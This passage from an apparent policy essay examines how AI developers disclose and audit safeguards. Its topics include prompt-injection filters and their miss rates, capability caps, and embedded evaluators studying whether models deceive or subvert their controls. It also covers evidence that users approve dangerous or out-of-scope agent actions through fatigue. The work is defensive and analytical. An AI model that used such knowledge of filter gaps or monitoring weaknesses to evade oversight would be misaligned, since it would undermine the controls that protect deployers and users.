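An assessor can test only what the standard requires, so a one-sentence warning to deployers about prompt injection would pass, however good the guidance turns out to be. Some other provisions would help more. Developers "shall" keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts, and "shall" publish cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of the model components they supply. An assessor could use these to confirm that a deployer received the same components the developer tested. But independent security testing is only recommended ("should"), so a developer who tested its own filter could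 conform.

An update can also make a certificate out of date. ETSI (2026) considers traditional one-time audits insufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining, and has published a method for automated, continuing assessment, TS 104 008. The method would suit the record cap, because software can request a 101st record every hour and raise an alarm if the database supplies it. Software can also rerun old attacks against a filter every hour, but a pass would reveal little about attacks nobody has thought of yet.

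A market for such checks is developing. In October 2026, the British Standards Institution launched assurance schemes covering high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) had already explored ways to improve the quality of independent checks.

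### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

An outsider without access can still check whether a company's published commitments are specific enough to audit. The most detailed attempt is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One or two researchers made the first assessment, two others reviewed every score, and the team published its reasons for all 780.

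The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

Companies scored especially poorly on risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, with every company below 25%. Some described the harm they wanted to prevent, and xAI gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage), but none combined severity with probability. If a company promises to avoid a catastrophe without saying how unlikely it will make one, an auditor has only part of the criterion needed to check that promise.

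Safeguards against misuse had the same gap. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical thresholds, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. None scored above 25% for showing that its safeguards would meet its own targets. Only OpenAI and G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, described any outside verification of those safeguards, and both left it to their own discretion.

G42 committed to annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under that limit, a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had tested a safeguard on schedule without having to report that the safeguard performed badly.

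The scores have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They measure written promises, so a careful company with a vague document scores lower than a careless one with a detailed document. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even one that is far too lax. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The scores are also becoming outdated, since Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. The study is better evidence of what an auditor could hold these companies to in 2025 than of how safe any of them were.

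Promises also changed during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but the August version of its framework did not include this commitment. An auditor who read only the latest version would not notice the change. A standard should therefore require a log of changes with reasons. Anthropic's 2026 revision came close to this with a long public explanation.

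### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

All twelve companies scored zero on one criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Two have since moved some way towards it.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto what the six METR staff publish, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees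 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Readers know this only because METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An earlier METR review (2025) had similarly tried to mark each conclusion that drew on nonpublic evidence.

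The METR assessment also made it possible to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. A developer could do the same by announcing that attacks succeed "in fewer than one scenario in ten" when its own estimate is 9.8%. Perhaps the best reason to have an auditor is that only someone who can read both versions would notice the omission.

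OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

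OpenAI's chief executive promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to run the pilot voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of the promise. That assessment seems right. An audit can have a narrow scope, as every SOC 2 report does, as long as readers can see where the scope ends. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and a standard should give every auditor that right.

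Evaluators with access can check things that they cannot check by testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether a company's monitors cover every place the model runs. An auditor with a list of deployments and a list of active safeguards could have found the gap behind the July attack on Hugging Face without testing the model.

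These arrangements do not yet amount to an audit of the email filter. Apollo and Transluce are studying how models behave, not how often a stranger's email gets past a filter. They are also writing research reports, which are hard to compare across companies. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

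### Checking a cap and checking a filter

An auditor would spend their time very differently on the two kinds of control. Auditors of financial software often test an automated control only once, because the same code handles the same request the same way every time. They then check that nobody could have changed the code without approval. An auditor can test the record cap this way by requesting a 101st record, reading the year's change log, and looking for other routes to the same data.

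A filter that stopped past attacks may still miss the next one, because the next email may be different. The auditor therefore has to judge the test behind the published rate, including whether the developer chose the attacks after seeing which ones failed, whether it had trained the filter on those attacks, and whether the attackers could revise their emails.

The auditor can also repeat the test. Suppose the developer reported 12 misses in 1,200 attacks, or 1%, and the auditor writes 300 new attacks of the same kind. If the true rate is 1%, about three should get through. Five would be only weak evidence that the reported rate is too low, because chance alone would produce five or more nearly one time in five. Twelve would be a serious discrepancy, since chance would produce that many or more less than once in 10,000 audits.

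Even then, the developer may have reported honestly, because attackers may have improved since October. The auditor should therefore also rerun the original 1,200 attacks on the original version. If about 12 get through again, the old figure was accurate when published and is now out of date. If 50 do, the developer needs to explain the difference.

| The auditor's task | Record cap | Email filter |
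|---|---|---|
| Confirm that customers have the control | Inspect the configuration in each product | Match the version tested with the version sold |
| Test it | Attempt the forbidden action | Repeat old attacks and try new ones |
| Look for gaps | Trace every other route to the records | List the languages, file types and attackers left out |
| Decide how long the result lasts | Until someone changes the configuration or adds a route | Until the model, the filter or the attackers change |
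| Give an opinion | "The limit held all year, except for five hours in March" | "The rate is accurate for this test on this date" |

The opinion on the filter is weaker, so a standard should not let a developer advertise both controls simply as "independently audited".

Auditors would also have to classify many controls themselves. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) collects 831 mitigations from 13 documents. It defines a mitigation as something that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, but it sorts mitigations by type of activity, such as governance or technical security, rather than by whether they reduce likelihood or impact. It also reports that writers use "red teaming" for different activities, so an auditor who reads that a developer "red-teamed" its filter still has to ask who attacked it and how.

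### Whether publishing a weakness helps attackers

Software companies have argued for decades about how much to publish about security flaws. Their usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets a fixed period (often 90 days) to fix it, and the researcher then publishes the details. ETSI's standard requires developers and deployers to publish a policy for receiving such reports.

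Publishing a software flaw can speed up both fixes and attacks. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that researchers had published in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full publication led to earlier attacks that reached more of the possible targets, but it did not change the total volume of attacks.

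Both results concern flaws that a company can repair. Prompt injection as a whole can't be repaired in this way, so a rule that allowed secrecy "until fixed" would allow it permanently. It makes sense to delay publishing a particular wording that gets past the filter, provided the delay has an end date, but not to delay disclosing that the filter misses some emails or how often it does.

The attack success rate gives an attacker very little. Someone who learns that testers succeeded in 18 of 40 scenarios still doesn't know what the testers wrote. The successful emails, the filter's exact scoring rules and the name of a customer with weak settings would be much more useful to an attacker, and none of them should be published. Published rates could help attackers pick the weakest product, but anyone can subscribe to a popular assistant and test it privately, so withholding the rate mostly keeps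 it from honest customers.

A well-designed cap should be even safer to publish, since it is meant to work even against an attacker who knows all about it. Publishing its list of gaps takes more care, because both a deployer and a thief could use an entry such as "Does not cover customer details in shared folders." The deployer needs the entry more, to know what to lock, because a thief who has control of the assistant would probably try the shared folders anyway.

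### What the laws let developers withhold

California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The rule is sensible because a reader can see that something is missing and an investigator can later find out what it was. Its weak point is the exception for trade secrets, because almost any bad news is commercially sensitive and a company could try to withhold a poor test result on that ground.

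The EU's code of practice lets developers omit sensitive commercial information, and details that would undermine a safeguard, from any public summary. It also calls for independent outside evaluation of the models it covers, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

Neither SB 53 nor the code's safety chapter provides a fuller version of the disclosure for deployers, who have to set the permissions, so a company that buys an email assistant gets the same redacted summary that an attacker can read.

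### A public, a deployer's and an auditor's version

An AI standard could get around this by dividing the disclosure, much as service audits do. In those audits, a supplier can publish a short SOC 3 report, which gives the auditor's opinion but leaves out the detailed tests. Customers receive the longer SOC 2 report, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor keeps the working papers.

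| Content | Public version | Deployer's version | Auditor's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | For the default settings | For each choice of permissions | With the tests behind it |
| Attack success rate | With the attacker, attempts and date | Broken down by task and setup | Every test run, including unpublished ones |
| Gaps | In general terms | In full, with steps to close them | In full, with evidence |
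| Successful attack texts | No | No | Yes |
| Redactions | Number and reasons | Number and reasons | None |

Developers could sometimes base the auditor's version of a disclosure on internal reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of company policies, OpenAI's April 2025 framework provides for an internal "Safeguards Report" that records the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it, their measured efficacy, the residual risk and notable limitations. This covers most of what the auditor's version would need, but only for the extreme risks in the framework's scope.

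The deployer's version would not stay secret for long if 50,000 companies received it, and some attackers would become customers to get it. The developer should assume it will leak and leave out working attacks. A confidentiality agreement should let the deployer tell its own users and clients what they need to know. Otherwise, the person whose tax documents are in the mailbox would have only the public version.

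Separate versions also make it easier to give different readers inconsistent accounts. The auditor should check that the public version fairly summarizes the private one, and should be free to say so if it doesn't. This check would have caught the difference between "not yet by a factor of 2" and 1.97 before publication. Each redaction should also have an expiry date, after which the developer has to publish the text or justify withholding it again. Attack texts might stay private for as long as they work, but there is no obvious reason to keep withholding the miss rate of a filter that nobody uses any more.

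## Do deployers act on what they are told?

Even an accurate, audited disclosure makes nobody safer if the deployer does not act on it. The company buying the email assistant could respond to the filter's miss rate by choosing another product, blocking outside addresses or removing the assistant's access to the payroll file. There is very little research on whether companies do such things after reading about an AI product. Most of the evidence on warnings, labels and approval prompts comes from doctors, web users and programmers, and some of these groups resemble deployers much more than others do.

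### The case that mandated disclosure fails

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the best-known case against relying on disclosure, concluding that it "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". They argue that lawmakers like disclosure because it looks like action and forbids nothing. Companies comply by adding text, which recipients skip because they already have more than they can read. Those who do read it often lack the background to use it. Each new disclosure also leaves less attention for the others.

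In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) want policymakers to identify which problems need regulation and then choose a response that would help. For the email assistant, that might mean requiring the block on outside addresses instead of a paragraph disclosing that the block is missing.

Disclosure may also make the discloser behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from people who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer guessed high. Those advisers suggested about $20 on average when this conflict of interest was kept secret, and about $24 when it was disclosed. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure made advisers feel morally entitled to exaggerate, and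 that advisers also exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, develops both explanations.

A developer might similarly feel free to ship a weaker filter once it had admitted in writing that the filter was incomplete. The analogy is fairly weak for a specific disclosure, because publishing a miss rate makes it easier for customers to notice if the next version is worse. It is stronger for a general statement like "no safeguard is perfect", which a developer could publish once and use for years to excuse weak filters.

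Some laboratory experiments find benefits from disclosure, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the discloser is lying.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. This objection is most persuasive when the readers are professionals. Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about consumers and patients who face an unfamiliar decision, often only once. An employee clicking through a notice about the email assistant is in roughly that position, but a bank's security team reviews suppliers as part of its job.

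### Doctors and drug warnings

Doctors are probably the closest well-studied analogue to deployers. They choose a product for other people, can change how those people use it, and have the training to understand a warning. The boxed warning is the strongest warning a US drug label can carry, and the FDA uses it for risks such as life-threatening reactions.

*Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 49 studies covering 16 drugs or drug classes. When the FDA advised doctors to monitor patients more closely, doctors generally prescribed less of the drug, but monitoring rose only modestly and briefly. Warnings reduced new prescriptions more than existing ones. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* describes the evidence on boxed warnings as mixed and notes that doctors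 sometimes switch patients to a different class of drug.

If deployers behave like these doctors, they will be more likely to change a permission once than to review the assistant's actions every day. They will also be more likely to act before they buy a product than after their staff are using it and the developer sends a revised figure. Both predictions are inferences from a different profession, but they fit what we would expect of busy people.

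More recent results also vary. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* compared prescriptions before and after montelukast, an asthma drug, received a boxed warning about possible psychiatric effects. The monthly trend in its use fell by 0.9 users per 1,000 patients relative to the change for other non-inhaled asthma drugs. If that continued for a year, about 11 fewer patients per 1,000 would be taking it. But *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* cites evidence that prescribers often fail to follow boxed warnings, probably because many patients have several illnesses and take several drugs.

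A warning might be more effective if it requires the doctor to do something, such as complete a signed form, but a case involving anaemia drugs offers only limited evidence for this. In March 2007, FDA issued boxed warnings for a group of these drugs used in both cancer care and kidney dialysis. *Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients* notes that use plummeted among cancer patients but not among dialysis patients, and that cancer specialists had to discuss the risks with each patient and complete a signed form. However, Medicare restricted its payments for these drugs in cancer patients in 2007, and FDA's programme requiring the form began only in 2010, so the form can't explain the early fall.

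A warning can also deter people from using something that would help them. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* found that use of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, fell by 38% in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, after FDA warned about psychiatric effects. The researchers thought the decline might have harmed public health, since some patients presumably went on smoking. FDA removed the boxed warning in 2016 after a large trial gave more reassuring results. A deployer that reads "an attacker can take any message in the mailbox" might likewise abandon a good assistant for a worse one whose developer had disclosed nothing.

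Telling the reader what to do instead is a partial remedy. Georgi, Tesch and colleagues (2020) observe in *Impact of safety warnings for fluoroquinolones on prescribing behaviour* that drug warnings usually name no alternative treatment. The filter's developer could easily name an alternative, such as running the assistant without permission to send mail.

Doctors also see warnings in the software they use to prescribe. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of these alerts and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of them. Many overrides were reasonable because the alert did not matter for that patient. But doctors who learn to dismiss irrelevant alerts may also dismiss relevant ones.

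*Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about dangerous drug combinations. One hospital sorted its alerts by severity, and for the most severe, the software would not continue until the doctor cancelled one of the drugs. Doctors there accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital. The 100% is almost automatic, since the software left doctors no other choice. In effect, the first hospital had replaced its most important warnings with a limit, which is consistent with ISO 14971's ranking of information below design. Doctors there also accepted more of the moderately severe alerts, which they could override (29% compared with 10%), so sorting the alerts may have helped as well.

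### Browser warnings and safer defaults

Web browsers show warnings to far more people, and browser makers can measure how those people respond. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. For SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot confirm that a connection is private, they ignored a third of Firefox's and 70% of Chrome's. Many users therefore do heed warnings, and the differences between the browsers suggest that a warning's design affects how many do, although the two browsers also have different users.

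Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, then tested a new design for Chrome's warning. It used simpler text, made the safe choice a prominent button and put the option to continue behind an extra click. The share of users who turned back rose from about three in ten to nearly six in ten. The researchers had also hoped to help users understand the warning better, but reported that they had failed.

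This result is encouraging for safety but not for informed choice, because the new design mostly worked by steering people who still didn't know what the danger was. Steering seems acceptable when one choice is nearly always right, such as leaving a site that steals passwords. It would be less acceptable for deciding whether an assistant may write to customers, because the right answer depends on the company.

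The browser studies are weak evidence about deployers, because a person trying to reach a website decides in seconds. They are much more relevant to the employee whom the assistant asks to approve a message.

Defaults influence slower decisions too. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a US company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation rose from about half to 86%, although employees had plenty of time to decide and a lot of money at stake. IT administrators face a different decision, but they too can leave a setting alone because changing it takes effort or because they assume somebody chose it for a good reason. A developer that offers the block on outside addresses as an option that is off by default should probably expect many customers to leave it off, however well the developer describes the risk. Even a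 well-timed label, such as OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" warnings, is weaker than a safe default.

### Who reads an AI product's documentation

Recent experience in American hospitals comes close to a test of disclosure to AI deployers. From January 2025, developers of certified health record software had to supply 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they included, such as an alert for sepsis. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), this information covered the tool's intended use, its known risks and limits, how its developers had validated it and how well it performed. The federal health IT office, ONC, called the information a "model card".

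In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove the requirement. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) says the proposal would also end a duty to apply certain risk management practices to these tools. ONC argued that most clinical staff lacked the time or technical background to use the cards, and that no public evidence showed "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened one item on them.

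The California Department of Justice (2026) objected that hospitals wanted more information. Its own inquiry had found that many hospitals relied on suppliers' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and had little insight into how the tools worked. It also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The department reported that 36 health systems had adopted the coalition's version of the cards.

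Neither side showed whether the cards changed anything. ONC had no evidence that anyone used them, but that doesn't prove that nobody did. California's inquiry began in August 2022, more than two years before developers had to supply the cards, so it shows that hospitals needed information but not that they used it once they had it. Survey respondents who say transparency is important may never open a card.

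ONC finalised the change in October 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports an expected saving of $1.55 billion from the whole rule, which also removes many other requirements. Most changes take effect 60 days after publication (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026), so the experiment is ending after about two years with no published result. Unfortunately, nobody has published a count of how often cards were opened, which the software could have recorded. A low count would not necessarily mean the cards were useless, since one purchasing committee that reads a card before rejecting a bad tool may protect thousands of patients.

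For models that anyone can download, popularity is a rough measure of whether users care about documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the depth of a model's governance documentation explained less than 1% of the variation in popularity. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of the 18 popular Hugging Face model cards it checked had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Developers who leave this information out apparently lose few users. But many people download models to experiment, and a keyword search cannot detect whether a limitation is honestly described, so neither result is much evidence of how a bank would choose an email assistant.

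Stating uncertainty next to a particular answer seems to have more effect than putting it in a separate document. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions and answers from an AI search tool. When the tool expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with its answers less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect. Readers can use doubt about a particular answer to decide whether to check it, but a permanent notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help them choose because it applies to every answer.

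### When people approve an agent's actions

Many developers ask the user to approve an agent's risky actions, which turns disclosure into a question the user must answer. There is now good evidence on how people respond to these questions.

| Who decided | What the agent wanted to do | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Any action that needed permission | 97% |
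| Users of Claude Code | Follow a plan it had proposed | 61% |
| Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment | Run one clearly dangerous command | 86% |
| Members of the public, asked about every action | Do something outside the assigned task | 40% |
| Members of the public who had set their own rules | Do something outside the assigned task, where their rule was "ask" | 67% |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The experiment is more worrying than the 97%, which isn't alarming in itself because most requests are probably harmless. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more requests.

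The testers worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than a programmer with real files, so the refusal rate in real use may be higher. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace these requests with an automatic check that interrupts users less. Still, the decline within sessions looks like ordinary fatigue, and a safeguard that catches one dangerous action in seven would have to catch far more to be a good one.

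The automatic check, a classifier, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. If the testers' refusals had been independent of the classifier's decisions, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. A developer who lists "the user approves each action" as a second layer should have to measure how much the user adds.

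People review an agent's actions better when they can see what they are agreeing to. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, though a user may reject a plan because it is inefficient rather than dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. Most people can't tell what "Run setup.py" will do, so it gives them less reason to stop than a request to "delete 400 files from the shared folder" would.

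But clear descriptions are not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action approved 40% of these seven actions.

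Another group first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the assistant later asked about out-of-scope actions, they approved 67% of them. Overall, the share of the seven actions that this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among the people who decided on everything, after Yan adjusted for other factors. Yet participants in every group reported feeling in control.

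Setting rules may have made people more relaxed about the requests that followed, but Yan's study can't establish that. The group that set rules saw only the requests its own rules let through, and Yan recruited some of its members separately instead of assigning them at random. The actions were also fairly mild, and no real money was at risk. The narrower practical lesson is that only "never" works as a limit, and people rarely choose it.

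Professionals may overestimate how careful they are. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. These answers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, although the two groups were different. The survey does suggest that people pay attention selectively, since 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully.

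Deployers could therefore benefit more from a few permission requests about serious actions than from hundreds about everything. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research designs and commercial agents, finds that products seldom limit requests in this way. Their users often have to choose between constant requests and an automatic reviewer they can barely control.

Anthropic responded to its findings by making the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans from August 2026. Users and administrators can choose otherwise. The change is a reasonable response to evidence that people don't read, but the classifier is still a rate-reducing control, though a better one than the control it replaces. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.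 Its experiment suggests that they will need to do this much more carefully than its testers did.

### "Fails 1% of the time" or "can do at most this"

The most important test for an AI standard would be to give some deployers a failure rate and others a limit on the damage, then compare which group sets safer permissions. None of these studies does this, so there is only indirect evidence.

The survey by Salerno and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. When asked what made them more likely to grant a permission, 82.2% of respondents chose an isolated environment and 81.3% chose a clearly bounded scope of access, but only 55.1% chose safeguards that constrain risky actions. Practitioners seem to find boundaries more reassuring than safeguards, and that instinct is roughly right. However, respondents were choosing from a list, and some may have understood "constrain" to mean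 a boundary too.

Research on other risks suggests that a vivid worst outcome can make people neglect probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked students how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For a $20 fine, the answers were $1 and $18, much closer to what the odds would justify. A deployer that imagines its payroll file on a criminal's website may similarly give too little weight to the fact that the chance is only 1%. If it sees only "1%", it may never imagine the file. The analogy is weak, because a purchasing team has colleagues, a budget and time to calculate, but it gives some reason to state the outcome and its probability in the same sentence and to test how readers respond.

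The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask IT administrators to configure a trial version of an email assistant and give each administrator one of three entries at random: the filter's miss rate, the worst outcome, or both. They would record whether each administrator blocked outside addresses and whether they connected the payroll folder. If 40% block outside addresses after reading the rate and 60% after reading the worst outcome, about 100 administrators per entry would usually be enough to detect the difference. The researchers should also vary how valuable the mailboxes are, because a good disclosure would make administrators more cautious especially when the stakes are high.

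Meanwhile, disclosures can at least mention something the deployer controls. A deployer who reads "The filter misses 1% of attacks" still has to work out what to do. "An attacker who gets past the filter can send any message to anyone, unless you switch off outside addresses" specifies a single change, which is the kind of request doctors seem most ready to act on.

### Whether a named safeguard invites more risk

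A deployer may also respond to a disclosure by taking more risk, which economists and psychologists call risk compensation. In a study of Munich taxis, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) found that those with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, apparently because their drivers drove more aggressively. But other safety measures have reduced deaths despite some compensation.

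A calculation shows how this could happen with the email filter. Suppose again that 1,000 malicious emails arrive each year, and that each one that succeeds costs the company £1,000. A filter that stops 98% of them cuts the expected loss from £1 million to £20,000. A manager who hears that the assistant is "protected against prompt injection" then connects it to the payroll folder, where each success would cost £50,000. The 20 emails that get past the filter now cost £1 million, so the company feels safer but expects to lose as much as it did without the filter.

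A deployer can sensibly take more risk when a working cap limits the possible harm. If the database releases at most 100 records a day to the assistant, adding a million customers to it does not raise the most that an attacker can obtain in a day. Salerno and colleagues interviewed practitioners who said they paid less attention to an agent's requests when it was working in a controlled environment, which is partly what such environments are for. This becomes dangerous if the cap fails, as the isolation did in Anthropic's security tests, because by then the company is relying on the cap to protect far more and its staff have stopped watching the requests.

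There is little evidence that disclosure itself causes deployers to take more risk. The survey measured what people said they would do. The taxi drivers could feel their brakes working, while a deployer mostly can't tell how well a filter works. A vague statement seems the most likely to mislead, because "includes advanced protections" doesn't let the manager judge how much extra access those protections can justify. The developer could instead show the worst outcome next to each permission when someone switches it on, so that the manager connecting the payroll folder sees what an attacker could now take.
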